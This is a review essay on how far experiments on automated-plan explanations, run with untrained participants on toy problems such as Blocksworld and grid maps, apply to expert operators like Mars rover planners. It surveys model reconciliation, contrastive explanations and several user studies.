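# How far studies of plan explanations on toy problems with untrained participants apply to expert operators

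## What is a plan explanation, and what would show that it helps an operator?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with planners, which are programs that work out in advance what to do and in what order. A planner starts from a description of the present situation, a goal and a list of possible actions. It then chooses and orders actions that reach the goal within constraints such as a deadline or a limit on energy. *Planning as an Iterative Process* (Smith, 2012) describes how NASA staff used a planner to draw up the daily activities of two rovers on Mars.

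An operator is a trained person who is responsible for the results of a planner in real work and has to decide whether a plan is good enough to carry out. A plan lists the steps but, as Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) point out in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, it leaves out the reasons for the choices. A plan explanation gives a person some of those reasons, by showing why the plan is as it is or why the planner did not choose another.

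### One problem with three blocks

Blocksworld is a small artificial problem in which a gripper moves blocks one at a time to build specified stacks. Suppose there are three blocks, with C on A, and A and B on the table. The goal is to put A on B.

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, set out the usual vocabulary, and the three blocks are enough to illustrate it. A state is the list of facts that are true at one moment. Here the list at the start is: C is on A, A is on the table, B is on the table, nothing is on C, nothing is on B. Any fact missing from the list is false. An action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which add facts to the list and delete others. To move C from A to the table, C must be on A and must have nothing on top of it. The move deletes "C is on A" and adds "C is on the table" and "nothing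 is on A". In symbols, an action $a$ is possible in a state $s$ when $\mathrm{pre}(a) \subseteq s$, and the state after it is

$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{dels}(a)) \cup \mathrm{adds}(a).$$

The domain formally describes this kind of problem: its objects, the possible actions and their effects. The same domain can be used for three blocks or three hundred. The planner's model of a particular problem adds a starting state, a goal and a cost for each action. A toy domain is a small artificial domain with few rules and a complete model. Blocksworld is the best-known example.

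A goal usually specifies only part of the final state. For example, "A on B" leaves open where C ends up. A plan is a sequence of actions, and it is valid if it leads from the starting state to the goal. The obvious plan here is to move C to the table and then A onto B. If all moves count equally, a plan is optimal when no valid plan has fewer moves. This two-move plan is optimal because A cannot move until C is out of the way.

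### Three kinds of explanation

Someone who looks at this plan might believe that the gripper can lift A with C still on top. They would then think that one move is enough and that the first step is wasted. The explanation they need is the missing rule that a block must have nothing on it before the gripper can lift it. Once they accept the rule, the shortest plan under their own understanding of the problem also takes two moves, and the planner's choice no longer looks odd. Someone who knows the rule but has not noticed where C is could make the same complaint. For them, the explanation is a fact about the situation, that C is on A.

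Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, gave this kind of explanation its name. They treat an explanation as a set of edits to the person's model, whether to its rules, its starting state or its goal. An explanation is complete when the plan $\pi$ is optimal in the edited model $\widehat{M}$, that is, when its cost there equals the lowest possible cost:

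$$C(\pi, \widehat{M}) = C^{*}_{\widehat{M}}.$$

Chakraborti and colleagues look for the shortest complete explanation, which is sensible but can leave out a rule the person needs later. In their example, a robot must tuck in its arm and crouch before it drives, or it may topple over, and the person knows neither rule. Telling the person that driving requires a tucked arm is enough to justify the robot's plan, so the shortest explanation leaves out crouching. The omission is harmless for this plan because tucking the arm also lowers the robot, but a person who has to alter the next plan might well need the crouching rule. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define a longer explanation that stays complete whatever else the person later learns about the planner's model. Their method assumes that the planner has access to the person's model, and that the person can find the best plan in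 a given model as reliably as the planner can, which is a safe assumption for problems with only three blocks.

A person who knows every rule may still ask why C goes to the table rather than onto B. Krarup and colleagues answer such contrastive questions ("why this and not that?") by turning them into constraints. The planner solves the same problem again, but this time it has to move C onto B first. The best plan is now to move C onto B, then C to the table, then A onto B. The explanation is a comparison of the two plans, which shows that the new one takes three moves and the original takes two. The person can then question the new plan in the same way.

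Such comparisons vary in how much they explain. In *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) work through a benchmark problem with two imaginary rovers and ask why one collects a rock sample that the other could have collected. Making the other rover collect it lengthens the plan from 53 to 63 time units. Fox and colleagues admit that this answer is not very satisfying, because it does not give the underlying reason. The rover that collects the rock sample cannot reach the site of the soil sample and does not carry the camera needed for the picture, so collecting the rock is the only useful job it can do. In *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020) object that two plans may also differ in ways unrelated to the question. They work out what all the plans that satisfy the person's request have in common, rather than producing one alternative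 plan.

Their method suits cases where no plan can achieve everything people want. Suppose the gripper is limited to two moves and there is a second goal, C on A. C starts on A, so that goal needs no moves. Putting A on B takes two moves, C off and A onto B, but achieving both goals takes a third, to put C back onto A. If someone asks why C does not end up on A, the explanation is that every plan that leaves it there must give up A on B. Eifler and colleagues call this a goal conflict, which they define as a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although dropping any one of them makes the rest achievable. Larger conflicts are harder to see. In their example of three parcels and a truck with 13 units of fuel, the truck can deliver any two parcels but not all three. With 16 units, the conflict disappears. Eifler, Frank and Hoffmann explain a conflict by the smallest loosening of the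 limits that would remove it, such as a deadline one hour later. For the blocks, it is one extra move. Extra moves could not reconcile A on B with C on B, because only one block fits on top of another.

All of these explanations take the planner's model as given. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) calls such explanations model-based and separates them from explanations of the planning algorithm, which mostly serve people who design planners. This restriction matters to an operator because the model can be wrong. If block B is cracked and nobody has put that into the model, every explanation above will be correct about the model, but the stack will still fall. Only a person who knows about the crack can catch the error. An explanation can help that person notice the faulty assumption, but it cannot tell them that the block is cracked.

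### What operators do with a plan

The most obvious thing an operator does with a plan is check it, which includes looking for flaws. Operators check the plan against the rules, the resources, and whatever they know about the world that is missing from the model. They also change plans by moving an activity, dropping one, or telling the planner what to preserve. Smith gives the example of an instruction to keep three activities but make sure that one of them happens before 4 p.m. Smith argues more broadly that people often do not know what they want until they have seen what is possible, so changing a plan can mean changing the goals behind it.

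An operator may also have to justify a plan to colleagues. Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues report in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN* that the staff member who built a Mars rover's daily plan had to present it at an approval meeting, where scientists and mission specialists criticised it, and had to be able to understand it, defend it and sign off on it. To defend a plan, the operator must not only be satisfied with it but also anticipate other people's "why not?" questions, including those from specialists who know more about their own instrument than the operator does. Approving the plan is a separate act, in which somebody accepts responsibility for it, often with little time left. Wrongly approving a plan may damage equipment, while wrongly rejecting one wastes a day.

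Operators may also need explanations after a plan has been executed. In *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, Castano, Vaquero and colleagues (2021) write that when a spacecraft replans on board, ground staff have to reconstruct what the software decided and why, and find faults that its decisions may have hidden. Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, want an autonomous system to explain afterwards how events departed from the plan and how it adapted. This problem can arise even with the blocks. If a photograph taken at the end shows A on the table, the gripper may have dropped it, or the program may have detected the crack in B and stopped. The original plan is the same in both cases, so it can't show which happened.

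A typical experiment measures how well participants check or change a plan, and what they think of the explanation. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, by Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), reports one such study. Its participants were lay people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In a session of 30 to 35 minutes, they planned a parent's afternoon in which not every goal fits (cooking dinner may clash with the children's match), and the researchers scored the result. Operators also have to give up some goals to save others, so the score is relevant to part of their job. But participants in a session like this don't have to defend the plan at an approval meeting or explain the next morning what went wrong.

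People's opinions of an explanation are weaker evidence that it helps than their scores on a task. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that people can be satisfied with a misleading explanation if it fits what they want to hear. Langley and colleagues suggest also using a more objective measure than ratings, such as whether people can predict what the system will do in a new situation. A test for operators would also have to include bad plans, because an explanation that makes people approve more plans is a benefit only if the additional plans deserve approval. A convincing study would compare the same kind of decision with and without explanations, on both sound and faulty plans. It would count the faulty plans operators caught and the sound ones they rejected, and measure the time both took. For defence and reconstruction, it would have to check whether the operator's answers to colleagues were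 right.

### External validity

An experiment's external validity is the degree to which its result holds for other people, tasks and settings. Even a sound experiment with careful random assignment can show that an explanation helped its participants with the problem they were given without showing whether it would help anyone else.

The task is one of three parts of external validity for plan explanations. A person can check a two-move plan for rearranging blocks by looking at them, so an explanation adds little. When a plan has hundreds of interlocking activities, there is much more to explain, and the explanation can confuse the person in many more ways.

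The time allowed for learning also matters. Sreedharan and colleagues distinguish a single encounter with a system from repeated use, and expect people to need less explanation as they learn what to expect from the system and come to trust it more. Their questions may also change. Krarup and colleagues mention a project to automate drilling in which users at first asked mainly about the model as a whole, to check that it was correct, and later asked about particular actions and their alternatives. A single short session would have missed these later questions.

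A novice is a participant with no training in the domain beyond the study's own instructions. It is not obvious whether results from novices would overstate or understate how much explanations help operators. If explanations work by filling gaps in a person's understanding of the problem, operators should gain less from them because they have fewer gaps. But operators also have knowledge that the planner lacks and firm views about how to do the job, so they may have more reason to ask why, and better questions to ask. Training in the domain is also different from experience with the planner, since a ship's officer with twenty years at sea has no experience with a planner installed that morning.

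Researchers could vary the participants, the planning problem and the length of the study separately. For example, students could spend a month with a realistic planner, or professionals could spend half an hour with a blocks problem. If a study changes all three at once and gets a different result, nobody can tell which change caused it.

Most experiments on plan explanations have given students or crowdworkers (people paid to do tasks online) small artificial problems in sessions of an hour or less. How far do the findings apply to trained people who oversee real planners and are responsible for the results? Where the findings don't apply, is that because of the task, the time or the people?

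## Which people and which tasks have plan-explanation experiments used?

In 2019, two years after proposing model reconciliation, Chakraborti and colleagues published the first test of it on people that they knew of. Participants explained and judged a robot's routes on floor maps. Later studies used other tasks. In *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020) asked participants whether a delivery robot had chosen the best route. In *VizXP*, Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues (2022) had participants repair a plan of their own, and Fouilhé and colleagues had them choose among a family's goals for an afternoon. In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026) had participants write the explanations themselves. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) offered no explanation beyond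 the plan itself. The study is included here because its participants oversaw plans made by a language model (a program that generates text), which is close enough to an operator's job.

| Study | Problem | Participants | Session | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborti and colleagues, part 1 | Robot routes on floor maps | 22 students | Not reported | Kind of explanation given | Most listed every difference between the maps, or gave the shortest complete explanation if asked to be brief |
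| Chakraborti and colleagues, part 2 | Robot routes on floor maps | 27 people aged 19–31, source not reported | Not reported | Correct judgement of the route | Large majority correct after an explanation; no group without explanations |
| Sukkerd and colleagues | Delivery robot's route in a building | 106 Mechanical Turk workers, 99 analysed | Not reported | Correct judgement of the route | Explanations multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 3.8 |
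| Kumar and colleagues | One package, trucks and aeroplanes | 200 people from Prolific, 170 analysed | Not reported | Comprehension questions; corrected plan | Diagrams beat text on the questions (5.4 against 4.8 out of 7), with no significant difference in corrected plans |
| He and colleagues | Six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight | 347 people from Prolific, 248 analysed | About 30 minutes (estimate) | Plan quality; whether trust was justified | Most participants trusted flawed plans, and editing made sound plans worse |
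| Fouilhé and colleagues | A family's afternoon | 131 people from Prolific | 30–35 minutes | Score for the goals achieved | Similar scores with chat and with fixed questions (20.8 and 20.5 out of 27) |
| Krarup and colleagues | Delivery, satellite, building and rover problems | 20 people from Prolific | Not reported | Content of the explanations | 123 of 160 explanations gave a cause |

Fouilhé and colleagues did not include a no-explanation group, because Eifler, Brandao and colleagues had already found in 2022, using a similar family-afternoon task, that explaining goal conflicts was better than not explaining them. Only two of the studies in the table report a session length, and both lasted about half an hour. The others gave each participant between two and twelve tasks, which suggests that their sessions were also short, but the papers don't include enough information to confirm this.

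### Explaining a plan to someone else

Chakraborti and colleagues used a search-and-rescue mission in their experiment. A robot is inside a damaged building, and its commander is outside with a floor map from before the disaster. Rubble now blocks some passages on the map, and collapsed walls have opened new ones. The commander's model differs from the robot's only in the starting state.

In the first part, participants played the robot. They saw the true map with the robot's route drawn on it, next to the commander's outdated map. They annotated the outdated map to convince the commander that the route was correct and that there was no better one. Each participant did this for 12 routes and received $10. The researchers excluded five students who had misunderstood the task. Of the 22 who remained, 10 were also told to use as little information as possible.

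Students who could write as much as they liked mostly marked every difference between the two maps. Those who had to be brief mostly produced the shortest complete explanation, which is also what the model reconciliation algorithm looks for. Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that the long answers were popular because the maps differed little and nobody was in a hurry. A few students did things the algorithm doesn't do. Some compared the cost of the route with the cost of alternatives. Some left out facts that the commander could work out afterwards. For example, a commander who learns that the robot drove down a corridor can infer that the corridor was clear.

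Krarup and colleagues asked their 20 participants why one plan was worse than another. The participants were aged 18 to 57, and their jobs included engineer, data scientist, carer and therapist. They read four problems in plain English, with pictures, and answered two questions about each. In the delivery problem, a driver has to take meat to a butcher and cereals to a grocer, and the meat spoils after 21 minutes without refrigeration. Participants had to explain why the job takes longer with the small unrefrigerated truck than with the refrigerated one. A good answer is that the meat would spoil on the quicker route, so the driver has to go to the butcher first.

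Krarup and colleagues tested each answer by deleting the rule or fact it mentioned and comparing the plans again. For example, if meat never spoiled, the two trucks would be equally fast, so spoilage explains the difference. They call such a deletion an abstraction, and could match 151 of the 160 answers to at least one abstraction. Most answers gave a cause rather than only describing how the plans differed.

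Many of the reasons were wrong, and 48 of the 265 that Krarup and colleagues extracted had no bearing on the difference. Many of these 48 came from the satellite problem, where participants blamed the time it takes to switch on and calibrate a second camera, although the satellite can do both while doing other tasks. Krarup and colleagues want planners to give the kind of explanations people give, so the form of the answers may matter more to them than whether the answers are right. But the errors give reason for caution about using novices to judge explanations, because these participants misread a problem that takes one paragraph to describe. No one tested whether the participants' explanations helped a reader.

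### Judging a plan

In the second part of the search-and-rescue experiment, 27 other participants played the commander. Each looked at 12 maps, which might be out of date, and asked the robot for its route. They then had to say whether the route was the best possible or merely workable. If unsure, they could pass or ask for an explanation, which appeared as corrections to their map.

Participants earned 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for getting an explanation. There was no penalty for passing. The researchers also told participants they would lose 400 points for accepting a route that the robot could not follow, although there were no such routes. High scores earned a bonus of up to $10 on top of the $10 fee.

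Participants who asked for an explanation were overwhelmingly right about the route. When an explanation proved only that the route was possible, they did not conclude that it was the best. Most found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and most strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. However, Chakraborti and colleagues did not compare these participants with a group who received no explanations, so it's unclear how many would have been right anyway. The threatened penalty was also a bluff, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations help people catch a plan that will fail.

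On some maps, instead of its own best route, the robot took one that looked best on the participant's outdated map, or a compromise between the two. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) describes how a planner can find such a compromise by weighing the length of the explanation against the extra cost of the plan. In the experiment, the robot's best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and took 2.5 map corrections to justify. The compromises had a cost of 8.5 and took one correction. Routes that already looked right to the participant needed no corrections but had a cost of 16.

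Even then, participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to caution, which the scoring encouraged, and to the effort of finding the best route by eye. The scoring alone may account for it. A right answer was worth 70 points more than a wrong one, and asking for an explanation lost participants 5 points. Anyone who intended to answer would therefore score higher on average by asking if the explanation raised their chance of being right by more than about 7 percentage points. How often people ask for explanations in such an experiment depends heavily on how many points the researchers deduct for asking.

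Sukkerd and colleagues included a group without explanations. Their robot carries a package through a building and is meant to meet three goals, which are to arrive quickly, avoid collisions and keep out of private areas. Collisions are a matter of chance, so the planner uses a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which an action can have several outcomes with known probabilities. The explanation compares the robot's route with up to three alternatives, each better on one goal and worse on another. For example, the robot might reject a route that is 5 minutes faster because the expected number of collisions is 0.4 higher.

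Each participant received a list of prices reflecting somebody else's priorities, such as $1 per second of travel, and judged whether the robot's route was the best available at those prices. In half of the problems it wasn't, because the robot had planned with different priorities. All participants saw the route on a map, with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness, and about half of them also saw the explanation. Each judged three routes, plus an easy one that served as a check. The participants were novices in robot navigation but very experienced at online tasks, since Sukkerd and colleagues accepted only people who had completed more than 50,000 of them and passed a qualification test.

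Explanations multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 3.8 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). Sukkerd and colleagues also write that participants with explanations were 3.8 times more likely to be right, which mistakes a ratio of odds for a ratio of probabilities. Their regression implies that when the robot shared the participant's priorities, a typical participant would be right about 68% of the time without an explanation and 89% with one. When the robot had other priorities, the figures are about 44% and 75%. Without explanations, then, people did worse than chance at spotting an unsuitable route, and they were no less confident about those routes than about the good ones.

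This study offers the best evidence in the table that explanations help people judge plans, because it had a comparison group and included plans that deserved rejection. Some of the benefit may have come from reducing the arithmetic participants had to do. The explanation supplied the alternative routes, and a participant with a price list and a calculator could add up the cost of each. Few operators have a price list, and they may disagree with their colleagues about how bad an extra collision is.

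### Changing a plan

In any test of model reconciliation, researchers have to deal with not knowing what participants believe. Kumar and colleagues solved this by teaching participants something false. They used a cut-down version of Logistics, a standard toy domain in which trucks and aeroplanes move packages. It has two cities with two locations each, two trucks, two aeroplanes and one package. Some participants learned the rules without the one that restricts aeroplanes to flights between hubs. Kumar and colleagues had renamed the airports "hubs", which made the missing rule harder to guess. The other participants learned the right rules but the wrong starting location for the package.

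Participants first made a plan that worked under their false version of the problem. The researchers dropped 30 people who could not make such a plan or who failed the attention checks. The rest learned that their version was wrong and received the correction, either as text or as text with diagrams of the plan. They then answered seven questions about the explanation and tried to fix their plan.

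Participants answered an average of 5.4 of the seven questions correctly with diagrams, against 4.8 with text alone. The difference in corrected plans was smaller and could easily be chance, with 70% of participants succeeding with diagrams and 63% with text. Eleven people answered at least six questions correctly but still failed to fix their plan. Kumar and colleagues blame typing errors and conclude that the questions are the better measure. It is equally possible that understanding an explanation is easier than using it, in which case a comprehension test would overstate how much the diagrams help someone who has to change a plan.

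Among participants who had studied computer science, 24 of 30 fixed their plan with diagrams and 24 of 41 with text (80% and 59%). Subtracting them from the totals leaves 37 of 57 with diagrams and 28 of 42 with text (65% and 67%), so the whole advantage in corrected plans came from those who had studied computer science. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that the diagrams are useful to experienced users. But these participants were experienced with computer science and its diagrams, so their results are weak evidence about a dispatcher who has spent years moving real packages.

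He and colleagues studied people who edit plans made by someone else, as operators often do. GPT-3.5, a language model now far out of date, wrote plans for six tasks: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a repair, setting an alarm, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. Three plans were sound and three were flawed. Some participants could edit the plan before the program carried it out, some could approve or correct each action as it happened, some could do both, and some could do neither.

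Editing the plans did more harm than good. On a five-point scale, the scores of the sound plans fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 in the groups that could edit them. In the alarm task, 95% of runs succeeded when participants left everything to the program, but only 75% did when participants could only edit the plan. Editing improved just one of the flawed plans, and only slightly. Correcting actions as they happened was more useful. In the Japan trip task, where the plan was sound but the program tended to pick the wrong itinerary, correcting actions raised the success rate from 6% to 23%.

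Before the program started, participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce the correct result. Depending on the task and the group, between 73% and 97% trusted the flawed plans. He and colleagues counted trust as justified only if the plan had full marks for quality. The credit card plan scored 3 out of 5, so trust in it counted as unjustified, even though it led to the correct result 78% of the time when nobody intervened. The currency plan is stronger evidence of misplaced trust. It combined two transactions into one step, but the program could carry out only one action per step. Without editing, the plan failed every time, yet at least 80% of the people who could not edit it trusted it.

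Participants who rated themselves as more experienced with automatic assistants trusted the program more and were slightly worse at telling whether it had done the job correctly. The correlation is weak and relies on self-ratings, but it is a reason to doubt that using a planner every day is enough to make someone a good judge of its output.

### How common is Blocksworld?

The most common problems in the table's studies are robot routes on maps and household errands. None of the studies used Blocksworld. Chakraborti and colleagues and Sukkerd and colleagues used routes, as did *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020), in which 100 Mechanical Turk workers rated seven kinds of explanation. Fouilhé and colleagues, He and colleagues, and the 2022 study by Eifler, Brandao and colleagues used errands. Kumar and colleagues used truck deliveries, as did Krarup and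 colleagues in one of their four problems. Another of those four is the only rover problem that participants worked on.

Researchers use Blocksworld and rovers more as illustrations than as experimental tasks. Kumar and colleagues mention Blocksworld to show how one might draw a domain, and Fouilhé and colleagues include it in the platform they built, but both gave their participants other domains. In *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015), Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues use a rover on a grid to introduce a way of making plans that people can follow without an explanation. In *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021), which belongs to the same line of work, 60 Mechanical Turk workers each saw one of three plans for a taxi, with no explanation.

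Problems with an everyday setting can be hard. Fouilhé and colleagues used a family-afternoon problem with 19 goals and 224 conflicts between those goals, and only 19 of the 131 participants found the best combination.

### Why novices?

The researchers in the table give reasons for recruiting the people they chose, but none says outright why they did not recruit experts. Chakraborti and colleagues invited students by email so that participants would know nothing about the study or its purpose. In the study by He and colleagues, the assistant was for everyday errands, so ordinary members of the public were its intended users rather than substitutes for someone else.

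Kumar and colleagues wanted a large sample. They complain that earlier studies either used subject experts or were very small, citing 6 participants for a planning tool by Eifler and Hoffmann and 39 for the search-and-rescue experiment. Chakraborti and colleagues, who ran that experiment, report 22 participants in one part and 27 in the other. Online platforms make large samples easy to get. Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, built support for Prolific into their tool, along with a simplified version for lay people. Researchers who recruit this way have limited control over who takes part. Of the 100 workers who rated explanations of robot routes, three gave an age under 18, and only two were older than 49.

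Two of the teams adapted their problems for people who don't know planning software. Kumar and colleagues simplified Logistics for participants with no background in planning. Krarup and colleagues wrote their problems in ordinary English so that participants would not need to read a formal planning language. These are good reasons not to require expertise in planning software, but they don't apply to expertise in the work being planned, since a dispatcher or a satellite controller could have read the same plain English.

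Fouilhé and colleagues took their list of question types from an interview with the future users of a planning tool at a manufacturing company, but ran the experiment with lay people, partly to stay comparable with the 2022 study. They acknowledge that the results may not hold for domain experts, the intended users of such tools, who they suspect would ask more complex questions.

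## What do Blocksworld and grid maps leave out of a real planning problem?

A Blocksworld problem with three blocks is small, but the number of blocks has no limit, and the number of states grows very fast as blocks are added. Size therefore doesn't necessarily separate Blocksworld from a real problem such as planning a Mars rover's day.

To count the states for $n$ blocks, imagine laying the blocks in a row, for which there are $n!$ orders, and then cutting the row into $k$ pieces, each of which becomes a stack. The row has $n-1$ gaps, and $k$ pieces need $k-1$ cuts. It makes no difference where on the table each stack stands, so dividing by $k!$ removes the duplicates. The total is

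$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\binom{n-1}{k-1}\frac{n!}{k!}.$$

In Blocksworld, three blocks have 13 possible states (6 with one stack, 6 with two and 1 with three), four blocks have 73 and five have 501. In *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, Helmert (2026) gives 58,941,091 states for ten blocks.

A real plan can have fewer things to arrange than a Blocksworld problem, so the number of things is not what makes it need more explaining. NASA's Perseverance rover has routinely used an onboard planner since October 2023. According to *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025), the first year's 200 or so plans contained just over 7,000 activities that staff had requested, or about 35 per plan. Slaney and Thiébaux's program in *Blocks World* finds the shortest plan for up to about 150 blocks.

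### Plans that anyone can check

Blocksworld stays easy as it grows because you can always solve it by putting every block on the table, then building the required stacks from the bottom up. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, point out that this takes at most two moves per block. Ten blocks therefore never need more than 20 moves, despite the 59 million states.

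Checking someone else's plan is easier still. A novice can follow the moves one by one and see whether anything is on top of the block that moves or the block it lands on. Often they can also tell whether the plan wastes moves. A block is out of place if the goal requires something different anywhere beneath it. Every such block must move at least once, so a valid plan is optimal if it moves each of them once and leaves the others alone. In the problem with C on A, A is out of place because it belongs on B, and C is out of place because it is on A. A novice can therefore see without an explanation that a valid two-move plan is optimal.

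The harder cases arise when blocks obstruct each other. Suppose A is on B and C is on D, and the goal is to swap A and C. Only two blocks are out of place, but neither can go straight to its destination because the other is there. One has to go on the table first, so the shortest plan takes three moves. Gupta and Nau call this a deadlock. In a large problem, moving one block to the table may break several deadlocks at once. Choosing the best blocks to move is what makes finding an optimal plan NP-hard, which means no known method is fast for every large problem. A deadlock is worth explaining because moving a block to the table first looks wasteful until someone notices that A and C are in each other's way, but with only four blocks the explanation fits in one sentence.

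Most untrained people can solve a small Blocksworld problem. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) gave 50 people from Prolific one problem each, with three to five blocks. Participants read the rules and saw one worked example, and the researchers expected the session to take 25 to 35 minutes. A valid plan raised a participant's bonus by 50 cents, and an invalid one lowered it by the same amount. Thirty-nine participants (78%) produced a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were the shortest possible, although the researchers had not asked for that.

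Eleven people failed at a problem they could have solved by putting everything on the table first, so Blocksworld is not trivial for novices. But making a plan is harder than judging one, and a second experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues comes closer to testing how well people judge plans. They compared 49 people who worked alone with 48 who saw a suggested plan from GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, time or mental effort. Only three people wrongly accepted a faulty suggestion. GPT-4 had solved about a third of the problems in the full set, so if the suggestions were typical of its work, around 30 participants saw a faulty one and roughly nine in ten of them rejected it. In the study by He and colleagues, by contrast, most participants trusted flawed plans for everyday errands. The difference may be partly because someone who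 has read the rules of Blocksworld knows everything that could make a plan fail.

The participants also knew from everyday life how objects rest on one another. Valmeekam and colleagues made a version of Blocksworld in which picking up a block is called "attack" and putting it down is called "succumb". The problem is the same for a planner. They gave this version only to language models, but it would better imitate a new operator's position, because everyday life doesn't teach people things like how long a camera mast takes to warm up.

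A robot's route on a grid map is about as easy to inspect as a Blocksworld plan. A person can trace it because the map shows the walls and the robot does one thing at a time. Steve Hanks criticized this kind of simplicity in a 1993 article with Martha Pollack and Paul Cohen on test beds, which are small artificial worlds for testing programs. In a passage that Cohen (1995) quotes in *Ecological Validity*, Hanks discusses two experiments in Tileworld, a simulated grid on which a program pushes tiles into holes. The program had at most four basic actions and complete information about its world, which it got without using any resources. Its goals were all alike and hardly affected one another. Hanks was writing about tests of programs, but each of these simplifications also removes something that a person might need explained.

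### What one rover activity specifies

Perseverance's operators choose the activities, and the planner decides when each one happens. The operators send the rover a file with an entry for every activity. *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) lists what an entry contains, and most of it has no counterpart in Blocksworld.

| Part of the entry | What it specifies | Counterpart in Blocksworld |
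|---|---|---|
| Time windows | Earliest, latest and preferred start, and a cutoff time | None; only the order of moves matters |
| Duration | Predicted length | None; every move counts as one |
| Power | Average and maximum consumption | None |
| Heating | Parts of the rover that must be warm | None |
| Shared resources | Equipment that only one activity can use at a time, such as the arm | The gripper |
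| Data and radio | Rate at which the activity produces data, and which radio contacts it may overlap | None |
| Dependencies | Other activities, and whether they must have succeeded, failed or stopped early | A block must have nothing on it |
| Priority | Place in the queue when the planner fills the day | None |

In an example from Connell and colleagues, a session of remote science has a time range of 11:30 to 13:30, should take 53 minutes and needs the mast and camera to be warm. A drive can start only after the science, needs its own heating and must not overlap with a radio pass. Photographs come after the drive. Under the old system, staff set each start time to the second, such as 13:12:34 for the drive.

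Other limits apply to the whole plan. The rover's battery must never fall below a set charge, and total power must never exceed a maximum (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020, *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*). The planner also adds activities that nobody requested, to heat equipment, wake the rover and put it back to sleep. These additions probably account for most of the difference between the 7,000 activities that staff requested in the first year and the total of more than 22,000 that Gaines reports.

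An awake rover uses more energy than its power source supplies, even when idle, so the battery recharges only during sleep. Heating takes longer when the air is colder. Moving one activity by an hour can therefore change how long a heater runs, when the rover wakes up and how much charge is left for the evening. In Blocksworld, by contrast, a move affects only the blocks and places it touches.

### What the missing features do to an explanation

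Concurrency makes explanations longer. Blocks move one at a time, so the reason for a move is usually a single block in the way. When activities can overlap, the reason may be a combination of constraints that are harmless separately. Suppose the rover's two-hour drive has to come after the science and finish before a radio pass at 15:00. If the science starts at 12:30, it ends at 13:23, which is too late for the drive to fit. The explanation has to include the length of both activities, their order, when the science starts and the time of the pass.

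Perseverance's staff have a tool called Crosscheck that looks for the smallest combination of constraints that keeps an activity out of the plan. For each type of constraint, such as the time window or use of the arm, it calculates when the activity could happen. It checks each type alone, then every pair, then every group of three, and so on, until it finds a group with no time in common. In the worst case, each additional constraint roughly doubles the work.

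Even the smallest combination may be only part of the answer. The planner places activities in order of priority and never moves one it has already placed. Crosscheck finds the earliest point in this process at which the activity no longer fits. Agrawal and colleagues note that once staff have removed that obstacle, activities later in the queue may turn out to matter too.

A planner that fills the day this way may leave out a rover activity only because it placed something else first, when a different order might have fitted both. In Eifler and colleagues' explanations, by contrast, a goal conflict means that no plan can achieve all the goals. An operator who assumes the rover activities conflict in that sense may give one up unnecessarily. To read the explanation correctly, operators need to know something about the planning algorithm. They could ignore the algorithm if the planner always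 found the best plan.

Concurrency can confuse novices even in small problems, as the irrelevant reasons that people gave in Krarup and colleagues' satellite problem suggest.

Uncertain durations make explanations go out of date. In Blocksworld, moves never fail and have no set duration. On Curiosity, Perseverance's predecessor, activities took on average 28% less time than staff had predicted, according to Agrawal and colleagues. Perseverance's software can use the spare time by starting a later activity early. It can also postpone an activity that isn't ready, and it makes a new schedule when one fails or ends much earlier or later than expected. Gaines reports more than 6,500 rounds of scheduling in a little over 350 Martian days, or about 18 a day, so an explanation of the schedule that staff read on Earth may no longer be correct by noon on Mars.

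An explanation can stay correct by being conditional, as in "the photographs will follow the drive unless the drive fails." But ten activities that can each succeed or fail have 1,024 combinations of outcomes, more than any operator wants to read about. Somebody has to choose which ones to mention, and a short explanation may leave out the one that happens.

A correct explanation can also be useless if it ignores what the person cares about. In Blocksworld, the only preference is for fewer moves, so "your plan takes one more move" settles the argument. The entry for a rover activity includes a priority and a preferred start time, but a scientist may also want the photographs taken before the shadows lengthen without ever having said so. Telling the scientist that an earlier photograph would use more energy does little to address that concern. It would be more useful to show that the model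 contains nothing about light, because then the scientist can ask someone to add it.

If a planner's model is wrong, its explanations can persuade people of something false. In a toy domain, the model is complete by definition, so a correctly derived explanation is also true of the domain. Chakraborti and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues also designed their experiments so that whenever the participant's model differed from the planner's, the participant's was wrong. But an operator who disagrees with a planner may well be right, and an explanation that convinces the operator otherwise then makes things worse.

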